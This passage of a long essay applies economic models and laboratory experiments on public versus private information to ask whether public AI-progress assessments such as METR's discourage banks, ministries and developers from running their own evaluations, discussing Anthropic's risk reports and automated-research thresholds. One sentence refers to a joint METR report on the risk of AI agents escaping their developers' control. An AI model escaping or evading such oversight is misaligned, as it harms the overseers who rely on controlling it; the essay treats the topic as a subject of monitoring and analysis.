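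In each of those equilibria, better public disclosure reduces research. Cai and Dong then assumed that investors have different research costs and know only their own, so they can't be sure how many others will do research. This leaves a single equilibrium, in which better disclosure can *increase* research. Cai and Dong (2022) explain in their slides that investors who know how many others will do research care only about how disclosure changes the value of research at that number. When costs are private, an investor who is indifferent between doing research and not doing it treats every share of investors doing research, from none to all, as equally likely. Disclosure may raise the value of research at some of those shares and lower it at others, and the gains can outweigh the losses.

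The effect is stronger when investors are more uncertain about the asset's value. *Public Disclosure, Private Information Acquisition, and Complementarity* (Cai, 2020), which uses an earlier version of the model, found that disclosure encourages research most when it is moderately precise.

AI shares may well meet the condition of high uncertainty, and some of the people who buy them plan to resell soon. Officials and safety researchers have no resale price to consider. They could have other reasons to want to know what others know, such as a plan for joint action, but Cai and Dong's result would carry over only if the effect of disclosure were also positive on average in that setting.

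### A test for a given assessment

Outside financial markets, a simple exercise can show whether a public assessment encourages or discourages private investigation. An analyst picks one actor and one investigation it might pay for, lists the possible findings, and writes down what the actor would do after each one, first without the public assessment and then with it.

The assessment crowds out the investigation if the findings would affect the actor's decision only without the assessment, and crowds it in if they would affect the decision only with the assessment. If the findings would affect the decision in both cases, the effect depends on whether the actor would expect to lose more by skipping the investigation with the assessment or without it. Before the assessment is published, this comparison has to cover each of the assessment's possible results, weighted by its probability.

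An actor that can adjust its choice by small amounts, such as the pension fund, will change its decision a little in response to almost any finding. A public assessment is then more likely to reduce that actor's private investigation than to increase it, unless the assessment raises the stakes or makes a separate question worth answering.

METR's finding of a speedup at Anthropic may have given sceptical officials a reason to order a check, but previously undecided officials might now be sure enough to act without one.

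## Evidence from forecasting, financial disclosure and laboratory experiments

Economists have tested crowding out mostly on students. Few organisations publish what they spend on gathering information, but in a laboratory an experimenter can sell evidence at a fixed price and count how much participants buy.

A better public assessment can change people's behaviour in three ways that are easy to confuse, and only the first is crowding out. People may do less research of their own. They may do as much research as before but give their findings less weight, as Anna did with her view from the window. Or their forecasts may become more alike.

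### Buying private signals in a market

In *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011) had students at Utrecht University trade an asset with an unknown payout. They ran six sessions with 16 to 20 traders each and analysed 20 rounds from each session. Before each round, every trader saw the same free signal about the payout and could buy one private signal for about 1% of the average value of their assets. The private signal had a standard deviation (roughly, its typical error) of 40, and the experimenters varied the accuracy of the free signal.

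| Standard deviation of free signal | Typical error of a trader's estimate without / with the private signal | Median share of traders buying | Average error of market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 55 / 32 | 69.4% | 35.0 |
| 30 | 28 / 23 | 52.5% | 15.7 |
| 10 | 9.9 / 9.6 | 19.4% | 19.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 / 4.9 | 19.9% | 12.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 8.1% | 9.7 |

(The errors in the second column follow from the standard deviations of the signals and the payout.)

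As the free signal improved, the private signal became less useful and fewer traders bought it. But some traders still paid for it even in the bottom row, where it was practically worthless. Across the whole experiment, traders bought more private signals than the theory predicted.

The theory also predicts that market prices become worse forecasts as the free signal improves, as long as some traders buy private signals and others don't. The evidence for this is weak. The average price error rose only once, from 15.7 to 19.1, where buying fell most sharply. That rise isn't statistically significant across all six sessions. It becomes significant without the first session, but that was the only session in which errors didn't rise, so leaving it out favours the theory.

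The experiment's main weakness is that Middeldorp and Rosenkranz used pilot sessions to choose free signals that would produce a wide range of buying. The fall from 69% to 8% is therefore good evidence that people respond to free information, but it doesn't reliably show how much they would respond to a realistic improvement in it.

### When more free information is on the way

The yes-or-no decisions described in the previous section can reverse crowding out. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) tested a version of that idea in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* They asked 156 students in Guatemala and the United States to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Both colours were equally likely, and 60 of the 100 balls in the jar matched its colour. Every student saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more draws, at a price per draw that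 varied randomly between 0 and 100. A correct guess earned 1,000 and a wrong one 300.

The experimenters varied when the free draws arrived. Some students saw all four before deciding what to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four after.

Suppose a student has seen three red balls and one blue, and has no free draws left. She is 69% sure that the jar is red. She would have to buy at least three draws before the results could change her guess, because even two blue balls would only produce a tie. Now suppose that she has seen two red balls and has two free draws to come. She is again 69% sure, but she now needs to buy only one draw, because the free draws supply the other two. Given the payoffs, that draw is worth about 15.5, as much as three bought draws would be worth without the free ones.

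As predicted, the promise of two more free draws made students who were 69% sure more likely to buy draws. The share of decisions to buy rose from 34.5% to 53.5% when Aycinena and colleagues compared different students, and from 31.3% to 40.8% when they compared the same students under both conditions. The effect on the number of draws bought was smaller and only marginally significant.

When a student's evidence was evenly balanced, the promise of free draws instead led them to buy less. The first purchased draw is worth 70 if no free draws will follow, because it decides the student's guess, but about 24 if four will follow.

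These students also bought too often. A student who cared only about expected earnings and was 69% sure would have bought about 6% of the time without the promise and about 16% of the time with it. The extra purchases that the promise encouraged didn't make the students' guesses more accurate.

All the students received four free draws, so the experiment compares free information that has already arrived with free information still to come. It doesn't show that people investigate more when they get free information than when they get none.

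### Less research or less weight

In *Welfare Effects of Public Information in a Laboratory Financial Market* (Ruiz-Buforn, Alfarano and Morone, 2019), 143 students at a university in Castellón, Spain, traded an asset that paid either 0 or 10 and could buy as many private signals as they liked. When each private signal was right 80% of the time, traders bought an average of 2.39 per market. Adding a free public signal that was also right 80% of the time reduced this to 1.73, a fall of 28%. When private signals were right only 60% of the time, the same public signal reduced purchases from 1.32 to 0.82, a fall of 38%.

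One result contradicts the three-step model. A free signal that was right only 70% of the time reduced purchases to 1.20, a bigger fall than the more accurate signal caused. The difference could easily be due to chance. Purchases varied enormously among traders who had the more accurate free signal, so a few heavy buyers may have pulled up their average. Each version of the experiment also used only two groups of students, and each group played ten markets together, so the 20 markets are far from independent observations.

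Most of the fall came from traders buying fewer signals rather than none, since the share who bought at least one didn't change significantly. The three-step model predicts this kind of reduction, though the signals in this market had none of the set-up costs of a private test suite.

Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020), in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, used many of the same markets and added new ones in which all the traders got the same free signal but didn't know it was the same. These traders bought even fewer private signals than traders who knew that their free signal was public. So people cut their research because the free signal was informative, and knowing that everyone else had it made them cut less. A likely reason is that traders profit from knowing what others don't, which corresponds to a negative coordination weight.

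In these markets, the public signal made prices less accurate mainly because traders gave it too much weight, and crowding out had little to do with it. Prices ended up almost 90% accurate with no free signal, but only about 70% accurate with a public signal that was right 80% of the time. When the public signal was wrong, it pulled prices away from the true value. Traders who didn't know that their free signal was shared bought the fewest private signals, yet prices in their markets were about as accurate as with no free signal. In nearly every market, the traders' combined signals were enough to work out the asset's value.

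In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) directly measured how much weight people put on shared information. They paired 288 students in Strasbourg and gave each student two equally accurate hints about an unknown number, one private and one that both partners saw. In one version, students earned more the closer their chosen number was to the truth and to their partner's choice, with both counting equally. This is Anna's problem in the park, and the equilibrium weight on the shared hint is two thirds.

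On average, students gave the shared hint more than half of the weight but less than the equilibrium amount. The weight was closer to five eighths, which is what people would choose if they thought only two steps ahead. Even when only matching their partner mattered, students gave some weight to their private hints. They could have matched perfectly by ignoring them. Students received all their hints for free, so the experiment can't show whether shared hints crowd out private investigation.

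People can also move their effort from one source to another. *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports an experiment in which groups of six students divided a fixed amount of attention between two sources. One source contained an error that the whole group shared, and the other didn't. A student who wanted only the truth should have given all their attention to the source without the shared error. When matching the others mattered a lot, students should have given all of it to the source with the shared error. They shifted only partly towards that source, and twelve of the groups gave it about 75% of their attention on average. An analyst who stops testing AI models and studies METR's data instead makes a similar shift.

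Experiments also cast doubt on how well people judge accuracy. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, found that people respond less to changes in a signal's precision than theory predicts. In an earlier market experiment by Ackert, Church and Gillette (2004), as described by Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, traders overreacted to public information when it was unreliable and underreacted when it was reliable. If users of AI assessments behave the same way, a mediocre monitor could crowd out almost as much research as an excellent one.

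### Central banks and private forecasters

In the two decades before 2011, central banks began to publish much more about their decisions and forecasts. Economists usually study the effect by comparing forecasts before and after an important change, such as the Federal Reserve's first announcement of an interest rate decision, in 1994.

Most of the studies that Middeldorp and Rosenkranz review found that forecasts became more accurate. Swanson (2006) found this for private forecasts of US interest rates, and Middeldorp (2011) found smaller forecast errors under more transparent central banks in a panel of 24 countries. According to Cornand and Heinemann, however, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007) argued that imprecise public information from Federal Reserve policymakers made the Fed's later decisions harder to predict.

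Forecasts usually became more alike too. Ehrmann, Eijffinger and Fratzscher (2010) found that professional forecasts converged in twelve advanced economies as central banks became more transparent. But Mariscal and Howells (2006) found that forecasters increasingly disagreed about the policy of Germany's Bundesbank and the European Central Bank up to 2005.

None of these results shows whether forecasters did less research. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz ran their study in a laboratory partly because private information is hard to measure in real markets.

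Convergence among forecasts is a poor substitute for measuring research, because it can happen with or without crowding out. In the earlier example with α = 0, each actor acquires 9 units of private precision when there is no public assessment, and the variance of the actors' estimates around the group's average is 0.09. An assessment with a precision of 4 leads them to cut their private precision to 5 units, and the variance falls to 0.05. If they had kept all 9 units, it would have fallen to about 0.046. Someone who saw only the forecasts would find it very hard to tell the two cases apart.

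Accuracy is more informative, because in the same example the expected squared error stays at 0.1 if the actors cut their research and falls to about 0.07 if they don't. The improvement in forecasts of interest rates therefore suggests that any crowding out was too small to cancel the benefit of the new information. This is only indirect evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time as the central banks' policies.

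Interest rates are also an unusually favourable case for public information because the central bank sets the rate that forecasters are trying to predict, whereas METR can't decide how fast AI will advance. When the central bank explains its plans, it gives forecasters information they could hardly have discovered for themselves.

### Company disclosure

Research on companies is easier to measure than research on interest rates, because one can count the analysts who follow a company or look at what investment funds charge. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz set the price of their private signal using the expenses of American bond funds, which they treated as an upper limit on what investors plausibly spend on information.

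Both measures are rough. An analyst can keep publishing reports on a company while doing less original work. Better disclosure also makes a company easier to follow, so it could attract new analysts who mostly repeat what the company has published. The number of analysts could then rise while independent research fell.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009), as summarised by Cornand and Heinemann, studied companies that borrowed from several lenders. On average, making information about a borrower public increased defaults, permanently reduced its debt, and left it with fewer lenders. This fits the idea that lenders react to what other lenders know as well as to the information itself. But the findings concern lending decisions, and a lender can withdraw credit without doing any less research.

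There is also little evidence outside the laboratory that investors rely too heavily on public information. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this evidence was still anecdotal, even for the credit ratings that many investors trusted before the 2008 financial crisis.

### From students to AI monitors

The direction of the main result probably carries over to AI. Students bought less evidence when they had good free evidence, even in markets that didn't reward them for matching one another. The effect requires only that people pay for information because it might improve their decisions, which should also be true of many banks and ministries.

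The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Experimenters set the prices and told participants exactly how accurate each signal was. Participants could buy a private signal immediately, whereas an outsider needs permission to study a developer's internal models. Students also kept buying signals when they were hardly worth the price, perhaps because the signals were cheap and the students had little else to do. A ministry has to defend its testing budget every year, so it may stop investigating sooner than a student would.

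Cornand and Heinemann's students favoured shared information even in pairs, so the small number of leading AI developers isn't a serious objection to the finding about weight. The small number matters more for crowding out, because a leading developer knows its rivals by name and may supply much of the monitor's evidence. The students in these experiments were anonymous, and none of them supplied the evidence behind the public signal.

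The stakes are also far higher in AI. Higher stakes should increase private investigation, but in the three-step model with a constant unit cost, they don't change how much each extra unit of public precision displaces. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, doubling β raises private precision from 18 units to 38 when there is no assessment, but an assessment with a precision of 4 still removes 8 units. The actors stop investigating when the assessment's precision reaches 19, rather than 9.

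Slow feedback may be the most important difference. The traders in Castellón learned what their asset was worth after three minutes, then played again. Practice seems to help people buy information more sensibly. In the jar experiment, students who bought an even number of draws always wasted the last one, because it could never give them a reason to change their guess. Among the American students, 13% avoided this mistake every time they bought, and 27% did when the first 12 rounds are excluded.

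People who forecast interest rates also find out fairly soon whether they were right. But it could take years to establish whether Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate in October 2026, and no one may ever do so. Without that feedback, users can't easily learn how accurate METR is, and they may keep relying on its reputation after its accuracy has changed.

The jar experiment is relevant to the timing of assessments because METR's users can expect it to publish more results. An official who leans slightly against emergency limits might order a small study now, hoping that it and METR's next assessment will together settle the matter. An undecided official has more reason to wait for that assessment.

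A direct test of crowding out in AI would need figures for what banks, ministries and developers spent on their own evaluations before and after they began to rely on a monitor. It would also need a comparison group that relied on the monitor less, because spending on AI has been rising for many reasons unrelated to the monitor.

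## What developers, states and analysts would stop doing

An actor investigates many separate questions, and a monitor answers only some of them. The three-step model simplifies this by treating private investigation as a single quantity. An actor should cut its own investigation first on questions where the monitor's answer is good, finding out alone is expensive, and it gains from coordinating with others. The table applies this reasoning to three groups. Its entries are inferences from the models, not findings about how these groups have behaved.

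| | Developers | States | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to know | How good their own models are and how far rivals have got | What threatens security and whether to regulate | What AI will do to profits, prices or jobs |
| Cost of finding out | Low for their own models, very high for rivals' unreleased ones | Moderate for states that can compel access, very high for the rest | High, and some evidence isn't for sale |
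| Gain from matching others | Positive in a race | Positive for regulation, negative for military advantage | Usually positive |
| No monitor can replace | Product tests and evidence for regulators and investors | Secret work on weapons and cyberattacks | Answers about one firm or market |
| Would stop first | Study of rivals and of the whole field | General tracking of AI progress | New measurements of AI models |

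### Developers

A developer needs to know whether a training run is going wrong, whether a new model is better at the work customers pay for, and whether the model is safe to release. METR's chart usually appears too late to help with the training run and is too general to answer the other two questions.

A company that plans to sell shares also has to tell investors what it expects. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. As Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic first warned in its share prospectus that it might soon meet this threshold, then announced in an amendment of November 10 that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model had not met the threshold,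 though that conclusion was somewhat uncertain. No monitor can tell investors on Anthropic's behalf what it expects from unfinished models.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the share of its AI research done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company produced the first figure. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its AI model, Claude, studied how staff did these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in them on a scale from no involvement to working entirely alone. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it entirely alone.

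An outsider could hardly have collected those records. But Anthropic's own model did the grading, and the share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude leads the quarter of the work that used to take the least time, research may barely have sped up.

Anthropic had weaker evidence in February 2026. Its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains METR's low opinion of the survey. Staff had to estimate the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest option was "under 50%". Five people initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported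 that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

A developer that expects METR's results to be enough to support its argument has less reason to run a better survey, so crowding out could happen inside a company this way. But METR also told Anthropic in detail what was wrong with the survey, and recommended earlier warning signs such as spending on the inputs to AI research. About five months later, Anthropic published how it divided its computing power, though METR's advice may not have been the reason. Still, a monitor that reviews a developer's evidence gives the developer a motive to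 improve it that publishing a chart alone would not.

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for automated research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, even the company's best task-based tests had become too easy by then.

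In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR used the same internal figures as Anthropic, so its calculation checked Anthropic's interpretation of the figures but not the figures themselves.

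A developer knows much less about its rivals. It can test their released models for the price of using them, and will keep doing so to win customers, but it can't test their unreleased models or question their staff. METR can see more than a rival can. Four developers gave it access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was about the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control. Similar access could allow a comparison of how fast the four companies are progressing.

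Suppose that α = 0, β = 1 and τθ = 1, and that a developer has equal stakes in understanding its own models and its rivals' progress. For its own models, a unit of precision costs 0.01 and the public assessment has a precision of 1. For its rivals' progress, a unit costs 0.04 and the assessment has a precision of 4. The assessment reduces the developer's study of its own models from 9 units to 8, and its study of its rivals from 4 units to none. Both cuts would be larger if the developer also wanted to match its rivals' pace.

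Monitors can also make private investigation cheaper. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic took its grading scale from Epoch AI and published its own methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. With α = 0 and a unit cost of 0.01, an assessment with a precision of 4 cuts private precision from 9 units to 5. If the monitor's methods also halved the unit cost, the actor would buy about 9 units again. A monitor that publishes its test software and instructions may therefore displace less private investigation than one that publishes only its results.

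### States

METR is a private American organisation, and some of its evidence comes from American companies, so a foreign government may doubt that its assessments are neutral. If it does, it should treat them as less precise.

Suppose the assessment's published error implies a precision of 4, or a variance of 0.25. A ministry suspects a further slant of unknown size and direction, with a variance of 0.75. The variances add to 1, so the ministry treats the assessment as having a precision of 1. With α = 0 and a unit cost of 0.01, it buys 8 units of its own precision, whereas a ministry that trusted the assessment would buy 5.

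Governments also have questions that METR doesn't try to answer. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR said it lacked the expertise to look deeply into automated research in fields such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some states have weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies with that expertise, and much of what they know is too secret to give to a nonprofit. A better METR chart would give them little reason to stop their own investigations in these fields, though they could more easily give up general tracking of AI progress.

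Large states can also demand evidence that banks cannot buy. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly to see what the company removed from METR's November assessment. If Congress did, a public assessment would have led a state to investigate more, as an alarming result led the sceptical government to do in the earlier example.

A small state with no advanced AI developer on its territory has little power to compel access, and it must compete with rich companies for specialists. If precision costs it 0.25 a unit, it buys only 1 unit when there is no monitor. With an assessment it buys none, even if it suspects the monitor of the same slant as the distrustful ministry does. It then relies on a monitor it doesn't fully trust because it can't afford anything better. Its government has few investigators to dismiss, so crowding out would mostly mean that it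 never sets up testing institutes.

In 2023 Britain announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. METR's chart appeared about two years later, so it can't have influenced that decision. It could have influenced the institute's later decisions about which tests to keep, drop or leave to METR, but those wouldn't be visible in its total budget.

METR wants governments to use its work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes all three of its main lines of research as helping governments track risk. METR also belongs to a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. These ties could lead officials to do less themselves, or help them do work they otherwise couldn't.

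Counting how often officials cite METR also wouldn't show whether public assessments crowd out private investigation. An official may cite METR's chart because the government has no findings of its own, or because the findings it has are secret.

### Analysts

Analysts in banks, funds and research groups have the least access. To replicate METR's time horizons, they would have to pay experts to do long tasks. One of METR's tasks, described by Understanding AI, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run faster on graphics chips, which takes a person about eight hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, three attempts at such a task would cost $2,400, and doing the same for 50 tasks would cost $120,000. A large bank could afford that, but it would get an estimate much like the one METR publishes for free.

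The bank would still have no access to unreleased models. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Results from unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

Employers and clients often judge analysts against a consensus, so an analyst who is wrong has an excuse only if everyone else was wrong too. This makes α positive for most analysts, which strengthens crowding out.

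Analysts who stopped investigating might still write as much, because commenting on other people's numbers takes little work. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that for AI to double the company's overall progress, staff productivity would have to rise about ten times more than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, offering a guess that progress would double once AI made researchers work about five times faster, and that a fortyfold speedup would do far more than double it. Such an argument can expose a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning, but establishing how much more productive its staff had become would take new measurements inside the company.

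### Forecasting something that a government controls

An analyst may also have little reason to investigate a problem if a policymaker will act on it. Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention*, gives inflation as an example. If a central bank knows exactly where prices are heading and always brings inflation back to 2%, a forecaster can predict 2% without studying the economy.

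In the model, the outcome is the true state θ plus the policymaker's action and some random noise. Everyone starts with shared information whose precision is τ0, the sum of τθ and τy. The policymaker also has private evidence with precision τp. It estimates θ and offsets a fraction μ of its estimate. In forming that estimate, it gives its private evidence a weight of

H = τp / (τ0 + τp)

When θ turns out one unit higher than the shared information implied, the outcome therefore rises by only 1 − μH units on average. The forecaster chooses its own precision τx to minimise its expected squared error plus the cost of information. Leaving out terms that the forecaster can't affect, this is

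(1 − μH)² / (τ0 + τx) + C(τx)

If each unit of precision costs *c* and the policymaker doesn't overreact, the solution is

τx = (1 − μH)/√c − τ0

or zero if that is negative. This is the three-step model's formula for α = 0, with 1 − μH in place of β. A well-informed policymaker who responds strongly makes the true state matter less to the forecaster, and so less worth studying.

For example, suppose *c* = 0.01, τ0 = 1 and μ = 1. A forecaster facing no policymaker acquires 9 units of precision. It acquires 4 if the policymaker's private evidence has a precision of 1, 1 if that precision is 4, and none if it is 9.

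Better public information can lead the forecaster to buy more research or less. The forecaster learns more about θ from it, which reduces the need for research. But the policymaker also relies less on its private evidence, so any surprise affects the outcome more, which makes research more valuable. With τp = 4, raising τ0 from 1 to 2 increases the forecaster's purchase from 1 unit to about 1.3. Raising τ0 to 6 reduces the purchase to zero.

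Some policies amplify the state instead of offsetting it, which makes μ negative. For example, a government might respond to fast AI progress by subsidising data centres. With μ = −1 and τp = 1, the forecaster buys 14 units, more than it would with no policymaker.

Whether the policymaker publishes its evidence also affects how much information the forecaster buys. Once the forecaster has seen that evidence, it can account for the policymaker's response, and any remaining uncertainty about θ affects its forecast in full. With μ = 1 and τp = 1, the forecaster buys 8 units if the evidence is published and 4 if it isn't. If the policymaker offsets only a tenth of its estimate, publication reduces the amount bought from 8.5 units to 8, because it then mainly gives the forecaster free information.

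Nieto-Barthaburu cites Patton and Timmermann (2010), who found that professional forecasts of US inflation and economic growth differ very little at short horizons. They concluded that the forecasters were using essentially no private information. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that official statistics leave forecasters little to discover shortly before the outcome.

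This effect is probably small for now, because no government steers AI progress the way a central bank steers inflation. It would grow if governments or developers agreed to hold progress to a set pace, because forecasters would then have more reason to study the people setting the pace and less reason to study the technology. Anthropic's chief executive has called for such coordination, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's figures would probably shift if it happened.

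### The trend since March 2025

Published research on the pace of AI progress has grown since METR released its chart in March 2025. Anthropic has published two long risk reports and its September figures. Four developers have given METR access for a joint study. Fithian, ErnestScribbler and Naam have re-examined METR's time horizons, and Redwood Research has examined Anthropic's productivity claims.

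Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own index in April 2024 and compares it with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both measures show progress speeding up, but by different amounts and from different dates, which suggests that Epoch's index provides some information that METR's chart does not.

Little of this work is private investigation as the models define it. METR and Epoch AI are monitors, and most of the re-analyses rely on data a monitor had already collected. Anthropic paid for new evidence about itself, but the models predict little crowding out of that kind of work, so its growth is a weak test of them. The models predict cuts in work that organisations seldom publish, such as a bank's own tests, a ministry's briefings or a developer's study of its rivals.

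Even if all of this hidden work had grown, crowding out could still be happening, because β rises as AI becomes more important. Suppose that α = 0, *c* = 0.01 and τθ = 1, and that an actor starts with β = 1 and no public assessment. It acquires 9 units of precision. Later, β doubles to 2 and a monitor publishes an assessment with a precision of 4. The actor now acquires 15 units, two thirds more than before, but it would have acquired 19 without the monitor.

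The public assessment may also have become less precise. Kinniment and colleagues say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. But The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR thought its tests could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, even above 16 hours, where its time horizons became unreliable. In the example, if the assessment's precision fell from 4 to 2 while β stayed at 2, the actor would raise its purchase from 15 units to 17. Anyone who assumed that METR was becoming more accurate would mistake this increase for crowding in.

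A researcher would need spending figures for individual questions to separate the effect of rising stakes from crowding out. A bank might pay to learn how well AI can write software, which METR measures, and how well it can process loan applications, which METR doesn't. Suppose the stakes double for both questions, but only the software question gets a public assessment, with a precision of 4. The bank's purchases rise from 9 units to 19 for loans but only from 9 to 15 for software, and the difference of 4 units is the crowding out.

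The comparison works only if the stakes rise equally, but monitors tend to choose questions that are becoming more important. If β had risen to 2.4 for software, the bank would have bought 19 units there too, and the comparison would not have shown the crowding out.

A researcher could avoid this problem by studying changes in public information that are unrelated to the stakes. If a technical failure delayed one of METR's assessments by several months, and banks and ministries commissioned more of their own tests in the meantime, that would be good evidence of crowding out. A researcher could also check whether outsiders cut their research on the four companies in METR's joint study by more than their research on other large developers, although the four may differ from the rest in other ways.

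The researcher would have to leave out legally required work, since a new legal duty to investigate would raise spending regardless of what monitors published. Most private budgets are confidential, but job advertisements for evaluation staff and government contracts for AI testing are often public. Both have dates, and many describe the work in enough detail to show whether it overlaps with METR's.

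## Whether less private investigation is a loss

If twenty banks each replicated METR's time horizons, at the $120,000 estimated earlier for timing experts on 50 tasks, they would spend $2.4 million in total and all get roughly the same number. A free assessment saves that money. Whether the saving outweighs any loss of accuracy depends on who suffers when an actor misjudges AI progress, and on whether anyone else would have learned from that actor's own findings.

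### The case for a gain

Colombo and Femminis took a game from *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) and let the players buy more precise private information at a constant cost per unit of precision. They proved that a better public assessment then always makes the players better off on average, however much they want to match one another.

The game is the three-step model with β = 1 − α, so each player aims for a mixture of the truth and the average action, as Anna did. It also assumes that whatever one player gains by guessing the others' actions well, the others lose. When all the payoffs are added up, the gains and losses from matching cancel, and the average player's loss is

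(1 − α) × (expected squared distance between action and truth) + C(τx)

Each extra unit of public precision displaces 1/(1 − α) units of private precision, which saves the players c/(1 − α). Their actions also end up further from the truth, and they lose αc/(1 − α) as a result, so their net gain is exactly *c*. With α = 0.9, one unit of public precision displaces ten private units, so the players save 10*c* and lose 9*c* through worse decisions.

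Public assessments cost money too. Colombo and Femminis assume that all users share this cost equally, and their result holds if a unit of public precision costs each user less than a unit of private precision would. A monitor with a thousand users could therefore spend almost a thousand times as much per unit of precision as a single user would, and the condition would still hold. METR, a small organisation with readers in many banks, companies and governments, probably meets it easily.

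### Morris and Shin's warning

Morris and Shin had reached a much less favourable conclusion about public information. In their version, players can't change the precision of their private information. Like Anna, they rely heavily on the public signal, so any error in it strongly affects everyone's actions. Morris and Shin give the example of Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that errors in the monthly figures were making markets too volatile.

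In this version, a slightly better assessment makes the players better off only if

τy + τθ ≥ (2α − 1)(1 − α)τx

When α is ½ or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so a better assessment never does harm. For higher values of α, the coefficient on τx peaks at 1/8, when α = 0.75. Harm therefore requires private information more than eight times as precise as all the public information, which means its typical error is at most about 35% as large. Apart from developers studying their own models, few users of AI assessments are likely to have private information that precise. Svensson (2005) argued in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Morris and Shin's paper of the same title, that their model favours transparency.

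Morris and Shin also suggested that the problem might be worse if private information were costly, because players would have less reason to acquire it. Colombo and Femminis found the opposite for a constant unit cost, since players who acquire less also spend less. Ui showed in 2014 how the two results fit together. If players choose their private precision, the condition becomes

τy + τθ ≥ (2α − 1 − 2(1 − α)/ρ)(1 − α)τx

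where ρ is the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit rises when τx rises by 1%. As ρ approaches zero, the unit cost becomes constant and the possibility of harm disappears. When ρ is very large, players barely change what they buy, and Morris and Shin's condition returns. If marginal cost is proportional to the amount bought, ρ is 1 and harm is possible only when α is above 0.75.

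The table compares the three cases for α = 0.9 and τθ = 1. Players start with 90 units of private precision in each case, and the monitor then publishes an assessment with a precision of 3. Losses are in units of 0.0001.

| Private precision | Loss with no assessment | Loss with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 90 | 19 from errors | 29 from errors |
| Constant unit cost: players buy 90, then 60 | 19 from errors + 90 spent = 109 | 46 from errors + 60 spent = 106 |
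| Rising marginal cost, ρ = 1: players buy 90, then 72 | 19 from errors + 45 spent = 64 | 37.7 from errors + 28.7 spent = 66.4 |

With a constant unit cost, the loss from errors more than doubles, but the players still end up slightly better off because they spend a third less. With a rising cost, they save about 16 but lose about 19 through worse decisions. A much more precise assessment would still help them. Their total loss returns to 64, its level with no assessment, when the assessment's precision reaches about 7. For players whose private precision is fixed, the assessment's precision must reach about 33 before they are no worse off than with no assessment.

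An α of 0.9 is extreme because it gives the actions of others nine times as much weight as the truth. With α = 0.5, the assessment would make players better off in all three cases.

Some models of prices and markets are even more favourable to public information. Hellwig found that when firms set prices without knowing what other firms know, public announcements always raise welfare because they bring prices closer together. Better private information can reduce welfare. In *Information acquisition, price informativeness, and welfare* (Rahi and Zigrand, 2018), traders learn from the market price and from their own imperfect research. Discouraging that research can make some of them better off and none worse off.

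### When actors already investigate too little

An assessment can make its users better off even if the crowding out it causes is harmful, because the assessment itself is useful to them. Crowding out reduces the benefit of a better assessment if actors were investigating too little for their collective good, and increases it if they were investigating too much.

Colombo, Femminis and Pavan found three reasons why actors might investigate the wrong amount, summarised in Szkup's slides on their paper. *Attention, Coordination, and Bounded Recall* (Pavan, 2014) extends the results to actors who divide their attention among many sources. The AI examples below are inferences from these results.

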